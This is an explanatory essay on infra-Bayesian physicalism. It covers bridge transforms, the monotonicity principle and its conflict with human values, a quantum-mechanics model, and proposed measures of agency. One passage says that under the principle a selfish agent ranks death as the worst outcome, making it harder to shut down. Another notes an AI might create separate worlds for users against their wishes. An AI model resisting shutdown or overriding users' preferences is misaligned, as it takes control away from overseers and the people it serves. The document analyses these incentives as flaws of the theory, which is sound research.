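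The result of this check also depends on what the person applying it already knows. Someone who knows that 7 × 9 is 63 will get a different result from someone who doesn't when they check whether the same universe computes that product. Kosoy and Appel noticed this and offered the partial reply that a person who has learned the product is part of the universe, so the product has made a physical difference after all. They left open whether this makes realisation objective.

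### Mixing two hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel give a two-state example in which combining hypotheses loses information. It can be pictured as a lamp connected to the program. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. Under the other, the wiring is reversed, so the lamp is on exactly when the output is 0. In both cases the lamp reveals the output, and the program is certainly realised.

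When we combine the hypotheses with a probability of ½ each, the lamp is equally likely to be off or on, whether the output is 0 or 1. The two distributions overlap completely, so the program can be wholly unrealised, although it was certainly realised under each hypothesis separately.

This seems wrong, since not knowing how someone wired a lamp is no reason to doubt that the program ran. The mistake is leaving the wiring out of the physical state. Including it gives four states. Output 0 leads to "normal and off" or "reversed and on", while output 1 leads to "normal and on" or "reversed and off". The two distributions share no state, so the program is realised.

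Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids the problem by transforming each hypothesis separately and mixing the results. They proved this is equivalent to keeping the states of different hypotheses distinct, as the four-state version does. A tester who builds a simulated world needs the same care. If the world scrambles a program's output with a random key and Φ leaves out the key, the transform can fail to detect the program at all.

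### Describing physics in more detail

Describing the physical states in more detail can raise the minimum probability that a program is realised, but never lower it. In the example with states A and B, if the two are treated as a single state, both outputs lead to it with probability 1, so the program can be wholly unrealised. Separating A from B limits the probability that the program is unrealised to at most 0.4.

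Suppose a closer look shows that A has two versions. When A occurs, it is the first version under output 0 and the second under output 1. The probabilities of the first version, the second version and B are then 0.9, 0 and 0.1 under output 0, and 0, 0.3 and 0.7 under output 1. The two distributions now overlap only at B, so the limit drops to 0.1.

Extra detail unrelated to the program doesn't change the overlap. If a coin toss decides between the two versions of A, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 under output 0, and 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7 under output 1. The overlap is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1, which is still 0.4.

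In a finite universe, small changes in the probabilities lead to small changes in the result. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part II*, the second appendix, from November 2021, covers this theorem. As the 0.9 in the example falls gradually to 0.3, the limit rises from 0.4 to 1. Kosoy and Appel warn that this continuity fails when there are infinitely many states. For example, a pointer might rest at exactly 0 if the output is 0, and a tiny distance to the right if the output is 1. The program is certainly realised at any nonzero distance, because the positions differ, but it can be unrealised when the distance is zero. A tester who represents continuous physics with a finite grid has to decide which distances count as differences, and the answer may depend on that choice.

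### Why no program can be ruled out

The figure of 0.4 is an upper limit on the probability that the program is unrealised. Any weight labelled unrealised can be relabelled as realised without breaking either condition, because the substitution then only deletes more. The probability that the program is realised can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1 in the main example, and anywhere from 0 to 1 when both outputs lead to identical physics. The original transform can therefore establish that a program certainly runs, but it can never rule out that a program runs.

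Kosoy defended this asymmetry to Filan by arguing that an agent can never be sure it has found every program its universe is running. An agent may describe its universe in terms of quantum fields, but something smaller could underlie them and be running programs the agent knows nothing about. The same is true of any finer description. The monotonicity principle, the original theory's awkward restriction on values, also comes from this uncertainty.

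Philosophers have long worried that if a system runs a program whenever somebody can find a mapping between the two, then every system may run every program. *Physical Computing* (2022) lists semantic, causal and counterfactual restrictions that people have added to avoid this. The bridge transform resembles a counterfactual restriction, because it requires the physical world to depend on the program's output. It therefore doesn't imply that every universe certainly runs every program, at least for an agent that doesn't already know the outputs. But the original version always leaves open the possibility that the universe runs every program.

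*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the original transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one that can show that a program isn't running. Roughly, the conservative transform starts from only those contributions in Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible, so it adds no realised computations beyond those the hypothesis requires.

The new version loses a property of the old one, as Ogren shows with a program that has two possible outputs, 1 and 2, in a universe with only one physical state. If the agent has no information, the program counts as not running under the conservative transform, because a single state can't depend on anything. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running. Narrowing the agent's belief has introduced a possibility that the wider belief excluded. This can't happen with the liberal transform, because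 the wider belief already allowed for the program to be running. Anyone who reports a calculation therefore needs to state which transform they used.

### Counting copies

Kosoy told Filan that her theory addresses whether a universe runs a program, but not how many times. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies of an AI, but it is unclear when they become one copy if somebody moves them into the same room, or replaces them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. She also saw no reason to count a computer as extra copies just because it has thicker wires. Her theory does distinguish between copies that receive different inputs, such as an agent seeing a red room and the same agent seeing a green one.

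The transform's result matches her view if the machines are reliable. One machine that always displays the output is enough to make the program certainly realised, and a second adds nothing. With unreliable machines, duplication changes the result because the second machine counts as further physical evidence of the output, not as a second copy. Suppose two machines each end up in state A or B with the probabilities used above, independently once the output is fixed. Under output 0, the four combinations AA, AB, BA and BB have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Under output 1, they have probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49. The overlap is 0.28, so the program is realised with probability at least 0.72, up from 0.6 with one machine.

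### Supposing that the agent follows a policy

To choose a policy, an agent has to work out what would happen if it followed each one. To suppose that a single program outputs 0, the agent simply discards every contribution that gives weight to another output. In the main example, this leaves state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1.

For a whole policy, what Kosoy and Appel call the naive definition keeps only the computational universes in which the agent's code chooses the policy's action on every history. This makes the agent responsible for what a copy of its code does even when someone runs that copy with invented memories. The agent would therefore have to allow that its own memories might be invented too, and it could never learn anything from them.

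Their preferred definition requires the code to match the policy only on genuine histories. A history is genuine if, in every computational universe in α, the agent's code outputs each action the history records, given what came before it. If the agent has used a computer to run programs, the results recorded in the history must also be correct.

In a simple example, an agent chooses 0 or 1, sees a blank screen, and then chooses again. Its code can receive three inputs: no history, "I chose 0", and "I chose 1". Each input has two possible actions, so there are eight computational universes. Under the naive definition, only one of the eight fits the policy of always choosing 0.

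Under the preferred definition, the number of computational universes that fit the policy depends on what the universe has run. If it has run the agent's first choice and the result was 0, then "I chose 1" is a false memory. The code may do anything in response to that memory, so two of the eight computational universes fit. If the universe hasn't run the first choice, neither memory is genuine, so only the first action has to match and four of the eight fit.

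If the policy instead responds to "I chose 1" by choosing 1, the same computational universes still fit, because an agent that follows this policy never genuinely has that memory. Kosoy and Appel proved that, in general, what a policy does on histories that contradict its own choices makes no difference. This was their only result supporting the definition, so they called the definition tentative.

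Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain of memories. Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical. If the sequence of actions and observations picks up where it stopped, nothing is missing from it. The chain breaks if the universe runs the agent on a long history without having run it on the earlier parts, or if the history includes an action that the agent wouldn't have taken. A tester could build each case from the three-input example and check that the definition gives these answers.

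Kosoy and Appel also compared their theory with the cartesian one. When there is a fixed boundary around the agent and the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, the realised computations are exactly the histories that occur. A selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, then expects the same loss in both theories. The losses may differ if something in the environment simulates the agent in situations that never arise, as Omega might in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can then suffer the loss from a situation that exists only in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that agents with other goals should be able to avoid, but they left the proof for later.

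A regret bound would be stronger support. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had not proved one for physicalist agents, but she thought a simple version was possible. If the agent could do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without adding to its loss, its loss should be the same as if it had known from the start. Failure to prove even this would count against the definition of a genuine history, because that definition is meant to let agents learn from their memories.

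### What the calculations can't decide

All these examples compare a definition with what people would say about the same case. They can show that the definition is too permissive for a grid of 63 items, or that it misses a program when someone leaves the wiring out of the description. Whether the real universe runs computations in Kosoy and Appel's sense can't be tested this way, because the transform leaves the hypothesis's probabilities for physical states unchanged and so makes no new prediction about them. In the one-state universe, the liberal and conservative transforms give different answers about whether a program might be running, and no observation made there could favour either of them.

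Ogren suggests choosing between definitions by finding a list of mathematical properties that only one possible bridge transform satisfies. No one has yet produced such a list, and Ogren's example shows why agreeing on one could be hard. Some people will insist that learning more should never introduce a possibility the agent had already excluded, and others that an agent should be able to conclude that a program isn't running. The liberal transform satisfies only the first demand, and the conservative transform only the second.

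## Comparing the theory's consequences with human values and quantum mechanics

The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism restricts what an agent can value, so people can compare this restriction with human values. They can also check whether the theory can describe a quantum universe like ours.

### Why running more programs is never worse

The liberal bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running, and the agent judges each option by its worst case. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case under every policy is that the universe runs it, so the agent has no reason to avoid running it.

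Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe can run the agent on neither of these inputs, on one, or on both. Suppose the agent hates the green room so much that it would rather not exist than see only that room.

| What the universe runs | Loss according to the agent's own values | Worst loss if more may be running |
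|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 9 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

If the agent knows only that the universe runs it in the red room, it has to allow that the universe also runs it in the green room, so it counts a loss of 6 instead of 2. Adding a green room on purpose also gives 6, so it has no reason not to. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proved that the worst case comes out the same whichever of the two columns it is calculated from. They concluded that one might as well require losses to look like the right-hand column from the start. This requirement is the monotonicity principle. In the example, it means that

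L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

"Neither" must be the worst case and "both" the best, although ties are allowed. The agent can still prefer red to green or green to red. It also makes no difference where or when the agent sees a room, only whether it does. (The four cases leave out entangled programs, which would add more.)

### Death, copies and worlds

Kosoy and Appel suggested a loss function for a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences. The loss depends only on the best of the lives that the universe runs the agent through. A life that stops early counts as if it had continued in the worst possible way.

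Suppose one copy of the agent has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 9. The agent's loss is then 2, and a third copy living in misery wouldn't change that. If the only copy dies after a year, when its eventual loss could still have been anything from 1 to 10, the agent's loss is 10. Kosoy and Appel call this formula somewhat arbitrary. But under any formula that obeys the monotonicity principle, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and extra copies never increase its loss. They point out that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

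An agent that cares about the wider world faces the same restriction. It must rank the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it can never regard creating a separate world as making things worse, whatever happens there.

Most people would disagree. They can imagine lives so painful that it would be better if nobody lived them, and they would object to someone creating a world of such lives. Kosoy and Appel accept that these preferences seem coherent and that humans arguably have them. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know. An AI built on the original theory could infer a user's goals accurately and still be unable to represent the wish that some minds never exist.

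### Four possible responses

Kosoy and Appel listed four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible response was that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. The two would then need a theory of cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, perhaps with a way to predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This response preserves the theory as an account of ideal agents, but it doesn't help the protocol, which has to serve users as they are.

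They also considered that something might be wrong with the formalism. They knew they could easily fix it by keeping only the contributions that realise as little as possible, but they were reluctant to do so because an agent that learned something new could then find that its belief included a possibility it had previously excluded. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

The third response is that nobody can be certain death is final. Suppose that ceasing to exist has a loss of 10, a miserable life has a loss of 9, and an agent assigns a 30% chance to an afterlife with a loss of 2. The agent expects a loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 from dying, so it prefers death to misery without breaking the monotonicity principle. But this response predicts that people will stop preferring death to torture as they become sure that nothing follows death, whereas many people have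 that preference because they expect nothing to follow.

The last option was to accept the principle and its odd consequences. One reader offered an evolutionary argument for doing so, which they admitted was speculative. Our ancestors badly needed to avoid situations that would ruin their chances of reproducing, so evolution gave us an obsessive aversion to some kinds of suffering. A preference for not existing could be a side effect that we would give up on reflection. Even if the argument is right about where the preference came from, a user who still has it after reflection would want the AI to respect it.

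Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do in practice. They considered a user who cares about what happens in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and an AI that adopts a monotone version of the user's loss function. They argued that the outcome would be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios. If the AI had to choose between destroying everything and an even worse future, it would choose the worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to.

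Kosoy and Appel did find one incentive, which appears when an AI serves several people. Suppose it creates one world for Alice and another for Bob. Alice has a loss of 0 in her own world, but Bob's contains things she considers atrocities and gives her a loss of 10. Bob's losses are the reverse. If only the best world for each person counts, both have a loss of 0, so this plan beats a single shared world in which each has a loss of 2. Alice and Bob would probably both choose the shared world. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

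About a year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

### The 2025 revision

Kosoy outlined the solution in a short post, and in April 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* set it out with proofs. In the new version, a hypothesis is a belief about which outputs are correct and which outputs the physical facts leave open. The correct outputs must be among those left open, and if the facts leave several open, the belief must allow any of them to be correct.

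That second condition has a sensible consequence. Suppose a computer runs a simulation exactly when a safety check outputs 0 instead of 1. The universe must then be running the check too. If it weren't, the facts would leave both outputs open, and changing the output to 1 would give a universe that runs the simulation when it shouldn't. (If the check had more than two possible outputs, the universe might run it only in part.)

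The new theory derives such hypotheses from descriptions of physics using the conservative bridge transform, which treats a program as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. Suppose the agent that hates green rooms is in a universe where the physical facts depend on what it does in a red room but not on what it would do in a green one. The conservative transform then gives "red only", with a loss of 2. Adding a green room raises the loss to 6, which gives the agent a reason not to add one.

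A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off one. An AI can also have a reason to avoid "mindcrime", creating suffering minds by simulating them in detail. It could instead use rough heuristics to narrow down how someone would react to something painful. Ogren warns that too much fear of mindcrime could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent may need to be willing to risk some, perhaps on a single trusted computer.

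The revision is close to the easy fix from 2021 and has the same drawback. Nobody has shown whether this drawback damages learning, as Kosoy and Appel feared, because neither version has a learning theory yet. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap now that monotonicity is resolved. Kosoy thinks part of the old monotonicity principle will survive in a learning theory. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone can guarantee about the agent's losses.

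The conservative transform can also make an agent too confident that nobody is suffering. If a hypothesis describes a prison only by its outer walls, and nothing about the walls depends on what the prisoners think, the conservative transform treats the prisoners' thoughts as not realised, whereas the liberal transform would at least allow that they might be. An AI that used the conservative transform to prevent suffering could therefore overlook it because its description of the world was too coarse, so a tester should try the same scene at several levels of detail.

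So far, the evidence for the revision is mathematical. Ogren proved that mixtures and intersections of valid hypotheses are also valid, and calls this weak evidence that the definition is natural. Kosoy, who is Ogren's wife, gave several rounds of feedback, and Cole Wyeth read a draft. No independent check seems to have appeared, although the definitions are finite and anyone could test them on small cases by computer.

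The revision may still conflict with human values in other ways. Many people would say that two identical minds in pain are worse than one, but neither version of the theory counts identical copies, so an agent using either can't care about the second mind.

### The measurement problem

An electron's spin can be in a superposition, a combination of "up" and "down". Between measurements, its state changes smoothly and deterministically. When somebody measures the spin, they see either up or down. The Born rule gives the probability of each result as the squared size of a number called its amplitude.

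Measuring devices and people are made of quantum particles too. If the same smooth law applies to them, the person should end up in a superposition of having seen up and having seen down, and the law doesn't determine which one they saw. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state collapses to match whatever the person observed. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen and a different version of the person sees each, so it is hard to explain what a probability of one third means. In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, the particles always have definite positions.

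In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed quantum mechanics as an open problem for their theory. It was clear how a physicalist hypothesis could describe a classical universe, but not a quantum one, which doesn't come with an ordinary probability distribution over states. They later added a note that there was a solution, which Gergely Szűcs published in February 2024 as *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. His work grew out of a question from Kosoy and uses several of her ideas.

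### A quantum agent with a memory tape

In Szűcs's model, an agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, it observes its environment, acts, and records the observation and the action on the tape. The agent and its environment together evolve unitarily, and the wavefunction never collapses. Szűcs treats the agent's complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy as a representation of free will.

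A physical state in this model lists the result of every possible measurement on the agent and environment together. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for each measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make at the same time, such as exact position and exact momentum. Szűcs solves this by applying the Born rule to each measurement separately and leaving the correlations between them unspecified, which is possible because an infra-Bayesian belief is a set of distributions. The model therefore assumes the Born rule without explaining it.

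The bridge transform then gives a belief about which versions of the agent the universe runs. Szūcs calculated the highest probability that no version sees a given result. He would have preferred to calculate the probability that some version sees it, but the liberal transform can't rule out any program, so the highest value of that probability is always 1.

In Szűcs's smallest example, a qubit (a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1) starts in an equal superposition. The agent measures it and then takes action a or b. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that nobody sees 0 is 0.5. Szűcs disproved the first claim he considered, that his model would give exactly the same probability.

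To see why, suppose the agent's policy is to do a whatever it sees. For "the agent saw 0" to be unrealised, the physical facts must leave open what the agent would do after seeing 0. The distributions for this policy and for one that does b after seeing 0 must therefore overlap. If the only measurement is to read the memory tape, the overlap is 0.5, as in the Copenhagen interpretation. But the agent and the qubit could in principle be measured together. Szūcs found a joint measurement in which one result has probability 2/3 if the agent always does a, and probability 0 if it does b after seeing 0, so the overlap is at most 1/3. The best possible measurement reduces it to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

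The same is true for seeing 1. The probability that at least one version of the agent is missing is at most about 0.27, so both exist with probability at least about 0.73. Szűcs therefore describes the model as a form of many-worlds interpretation, but one that assigns meaningful probabilities to sets of branches.

He also proved a weaker agreement with the Copenhagen interpretation. If an event has Born probability P, the highest probability that no version of the agent sees it lies between 1 − √(P(2 − P)) and 1 − P.

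| Born probability of the event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The two interpretations nearly agree when P is near 0 or 1, which is enough to recover ordinary statistics. Suppose an agent measures 10,000 such qubits. By the Born rule, the fraction of 0s will almost certainly be between 45% and 55%, so some version of the agent almost certainly sees a fraction in that range. The model doesn't require any version to see a fraction outside that range, except with a tiny probability, but it can't rule such versions out.

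Some features of the model seem strange. A version of the agent that has made the first few observations can be more firmly realised than all the longer histories that continue from it, which Szūcs loosely compares to branches disappearing. He also thinks the exact agreement with the Copenhagen interpretation might return as the number of available actions grows. If so, the number of actions available to an agent would affect how many versions of it exist.

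### Decisions in a quantum world

The original theory counts only the best-off copy, so a selfish agent in Szűcs's model is optimistic. Suppose that seeing 0 brings no loss and seeing 1 brings a loss of 1. By the usual calculation, the expected loss is 0.5. In the model, the agent incurs the loss only if no version of it sees 0, so its loss is about 0.13. An ordinary agent would therefore prefer a certain loss of 0.3 to this gamble, while the agent in the model would choose the gamble.

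Szűcs proved that the difference fades over time if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. The best achievable average loss per step then approaches the usual figure, and a policy close to optimal by one calculation is also close to optimal by the other. The result fails if the first observation fixes the agent's losses forever. This exception matters because people concerned about AI worry most about outcomes that nobody can undo.

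He also applied the model to the Wigner's friend thought experiment. The friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and then acts, and Wigner measures the whole laboratory from outside. Suppose the friend takes the same action whatever she sees. If her observation doesn't cause collapse, Wigner is certain to get one particular result. If she believes it does, she will expect two possible results with probability 0.5 each. Szűcs chose losses for which the best policy depends on whether collapse is assumed, and his model selects the policy that is best without collapse.

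If someone could make Wigner's measurement on a real laboratory, the result would show whether the friend's observation had caused a collapse. Finding no collapse wouldn't favour infra-Bayesian physicalism over the ordinary many-worlds interpretation, because the infra-Bayesian model uses the Born rule for every measurement and so predicts the same frequencies as standard quantum mechanics without collapse. Infra-Bayesian physicalism differs from many-worlds only about which versions of the agent exist, and no version can check whether the others do.

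### Objections to the quantum model

Szūcs, who says he isn't an expert on interpretations of quantum mechanics, acknowledges several limitations. The model divides the universe into an agent and an environment, a boundary that Kosoy and Appel set out to remove. It also assumes that the universe depends on the agent's policy. In a realistic version, this dependence would come from a "theory of origin" that explains how the agent arose, but nobody has formalised one. He adds that ordinary goals can be hard to translate into losses that depend only on computations.

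He isn't fully satisfied with the bridge transform either. Its definition allows any substitution of one computational universe for another, which seems unnatural to him when those universes are made up of many separate programs. His results mainly require a substitution that takes any policy to any other, so he thinks they may still hold if the definition changes.

One reader asked whether any mathematically precise interpretation, such as a de Broglie–Bohm universe with a definite starting point, could have an infra-Bayesian version. Szūcs agreed that an agent could make decisions within many interpretations, for example by weighting each world by its Born probability. He objected that the expected loss would then depend on how someone chose to describe the universe and divide it into worlds. Basing losses on computations is meant to make them carry over from one description to another.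 But this reply only addresses values. If other interpretations can also reproduce the Born statistics within the same framework, reproducing them is little evidence for this one.

### A fault and a fit

The comparison with human values is the stronger test, because the theory failed it. The monotonicity principle followed from Kosoy and Appel's definitions and wasn't chosen to match any intuition about suffering. It contradicted what most people believe, and Kosoy eventually changed the definitions. More than three years passed between the original article and the published proofs.

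The quantum model could also have failed, by implying that common results are often unrealised, which would have been hard to reconcile with experience. Szūcs proved that it doesn't imply this. But when the model failed to agree exactly with Copenhagen, he could describe it as a kind of many-worlds interpretation instead, and no experiment contradicted that description. The model shows that the original theory can accommodate known physics, at least for a toy agent and with the Born rule assumed.

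That result doesn't automatically carry over to the revised theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that several of the quantum proofs rely on monotonicity, and suggests redoing the work as future research. The change may also affect how a quantum agent's belief is defined. Szūcs defines it by starting with finite sets of measurements and keeping only what is consistent with all of them. This works because, with the liberal transform, adding a measurement can only narrow the belief. With the conservative transform, a program can count as certainly not running until somebody adds a measurement that reveals its output, and as certainly running afterwards. No probability distribution is consistent with both, so the revised theory will need a new definition.

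## Testing whether a program can be recognised as an agent

The bridge transform gives an AI a belief about which programs its universe runs, but most programs have no goals. Before the AI can look for its user, it has to work out which programs are agents. Kosoy has proposed two measures of agency, one with Appel in the original 2021 theory and another in her 2023 account of the agenda.

### The 2021 measure

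Imagine that a program had followed a policy drawn at random from the baseline distribution instead of its own. If a random policy would probably have done just as well, the program shows little agency:

agency in bits = −log₂(probability that a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as the program's own).

One policy does at least as well as another if its expected loss is no higher. The tester chooses the loss function, the prior and the baseline. The full version uses the bridge transform to calculate the losses.

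For example, a program that makes ten yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. With a uniform baseline, a uniquely best policy scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If 32 policies, including the program's own, do at least as well as the program's own, the score is −log₂(32/1,024) = 5 bits. The worst policy scores 0, and so does every policy if the decisions don't affect the loss. A score of 5 bits is weak evidence, because a random policy has up to a 1 in 32 chance of reaching it.

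Kosoy and Appel suggested a baseline that favours simple policies. Suppose the best policy is to always answer yes, and the baseline gives it a probability of 1/8. The program then scores only 3 bits, which seems right, since a switch stuck on yes would do as well.

The measure needs a loss function as an input, and a tester who searches for the best-fitting one will find agency in every program. Any list of ten answers is uniquely best for the goal of giving exactly those answers, so with a uniform baseline every program scores 10 bits for some goal.

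No program can have infinite agency by this measure, but Kosoy and Appel expected programs with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist. Such a program would read its own source code and search by brute force for a policy very close to the best one.

### The 2023 measure

Kosoy's later measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure or ADAM, searches over goals but subtracts the length of their descriptions:

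g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here π is the policy under test, U is a utility function and K is description complexity. M is a universal programming language, which sets the agent's supposed prior by determining which hypotheses count as simple. The minimum covers every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least π's. The supremum (sup) is the highest value over all pairs of U and M, or the limit the values approach if none is highest.

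Suppose the simplest policy that plays chess as well as a certain program takes 5,000 bits to describe, and the goal of playing chess well plus a suitable prior takes 1,000. The program then scores at least 4,000 bits. A list of random answers may also take 5,000 bits, but so does the goal of giving exactly those answers, so interpreting the list as pursuing that goal yields a score of about 0. A rock's policy of doing nothing takes only a few bits, so no goal can give it a high score.

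Kosoy lists several properties that she says are easy to check. AIXI has an infinite score. A computable policy scores at most about its description complexity, so she reads the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. For every number n, some computable policy scores at least n, with nearly all the bits in its description contributing to its agency. Changing the language used to measure description complexity changes scores by at most a constant.

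She also considers two variants. One replaces the length of the shortest rival policy with the 2021 formula, using a baseline that favours simple policies, and still subtracts the complexity of the goal and the prior. The other averages over goals and priors instead of taking the best pair. Nobody has shown whether all three versions agree up to a constant.

### Why a good planner can score badly

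A policy's score can't be much higher than its description complexity, and programs that search for good actions can be short. One reader pointed out that a program might pursue its goal extremely well by searching a vast number of possibilities and still get a low score. Increasing a chess program's search depth from 2 moves to 20 adds only a few bits to its code, so the limit on its score rises by at most a few bits.

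In a small world where a computer can evaluate every policy, the same argument limits all scores. "Try every policy and follow the best one for this goal" is a short program, roughly as long as the goal's description plus a constant c, and no policy does better at the goal. The score subtracts the length of the goal's description, so it is at most about c, whatever policy is tested. AIXI can exceed this limit only because its expected utilities are uncomputable.

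Kosoy agreed that this problem is important. She regards the present formula as a toy model and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as description length, so anyone who builds a small test has to change the formula before running it.

### Random and finite-state policies

A short program can produce a highly complex policy only if it flips coins. A 50-bit program that fills a table with a million random answers will usually produce a policy of about a million bits. If such random policies counted as highly agentic, the AI would find agents in noise. Kosoy conjectures that, for any computable procedure that turns coin flips into policies, the average agency of the results is no more than about the description complexity of the procedure, which is 50 bits here. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) says that random policies get nearly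 zero on her measure, but Kosoy states this only as a conjecture.

Another open question is how much agency a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states, can have. At each step, the machine's current state and observation determine its action and next state. Describing a machine with n states takes at most about n log n bits, so its agency can't grow faster than that. Kosoy asks whether machines can come close to this limit, and in particular whether some n-state machines have agency that grows in proportion to n. She also asks how closely spaced the possible agency scores are.

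A reader suggested a much lower limit, based on a program that tries every small machine and copies the best. Kosoy replied that this program couldn't identify the best one, because the expected utilities depend on an uncomputable prior.

### Substitutes for description complexity

No algorithm can calculate description complexity for every object. A tester who finds a 300-bit program for a policy knows that the policy's complexity is at most 300 bits, but usually can't rule out a shorter program. Testers can use several practical substitutes for the exact value.

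| Substitute | Main error |
|---|---|
| Length after file compression | Too high when the compressor misses a pattern, as it would with the digits of π |
| Number of states in the smallest equivalent machine | Too high for behaviour such as counting to a million, which needs many states but little code |
| Search through all short programs, with a time limit | Misses programs that are short but slow |
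| Uniform baseline | Treats "always yes" as no simpler than a patternless list |
| Random draws from the baseline | Can't resolve high scores: a million draws reach only about 20 bits |

These errors can push ADAM in either direction, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. Overestimating a goal's complexity lowers the score, but overestimating a rival policy's complexity raises it. Leaving out goals can also lower the score, and leaving out simple rivals can raise it.

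The choice of language also affects the scores. A constant of 200 bits hardly matters when scores run to millions, but it can swamp scores that only reach 20. A tester should repeat the calculation in at least two languages and trust only rankings that hold in every language tested.

### Coherence in toy environments

Several groups have run experiments on related definitions, but none of those experiments computed either of Kosoy's measures. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) came closest in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They said Kosoy's definitions seemed incomputable but suggested that a strategy like theirs might estimate them, which they left to further work.

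One study defines a policy's coherence as a ratio. The numerator is the chance of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and then choosing a policy that is optimal for it. The denominator is the chance of drawing the policy directly from all possible policies. To estimate the ratio, the study trained a classifier to guess which method had produced a policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's estimated coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

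Coherence is similar to Kosoy's averaging variant but simpler. Suppose there are four policies and two equally likely goals, and one policy is best for one goal and second best for the other. That policy is optimal with probability 1/2, and a random draw would pick it with probability 1/4, so its coherence is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, or 1 bit on a logarithmic scale. Kosoy's averaging variant, with uniform distributions, also counts the goal for which the policy is second best. The chance that a random policy does at least as well is 1/4 for one goal and 1/2 for the other, and the inverses average to (4 + 2)/2 = 3, or about 1.6 bits. Kosoy's version also weights goals by simplicity and considers different priors.

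Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which every action had a fixed result and at least one action in every state left the agent where it was. In half the worlds, they computed an optimal policy for a reward function that rewarded a random selection of moves, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Combining clues raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

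The clues make sense because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, while an optimal one usually keeps moving until it finds a reward. But the labels came from the definition itself, so the experiment shows that a classifier can learn this distinction without testing whether it matches what people mean by an agent. The classifiers also failed to distinguish policies optimal for sparse rewards from those optimal for rewards on every move. This counts against using sparsity in place of Kosoy's simplicity, although the two kinds of reward produced nearly the same policies in such small worlds.

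The project then moved to Taxi, a standard game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, a follow-up post, reports that the classifiers correctly judged new policies that seemed intuitively coherent or incoherent. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence on this point as inconclusive. In one check, they altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states, chosen at random, where it had previously stayed put. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. Random changes shouldn't make a taxi better at pursuing a goal, so the classifier may simply have given higher ratings to policies that moved the taxi more.

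They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model, on mathematics problems, using the training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word), from ten random tokens or from only one. A classifier using the models' activations correctly ranked them by how sparse their training signal was, even when the models had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training can be detected, but it doesn't make a model an agent.

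### Agents and devices

An older approach compares how well two kinds of explanation predict a system's behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

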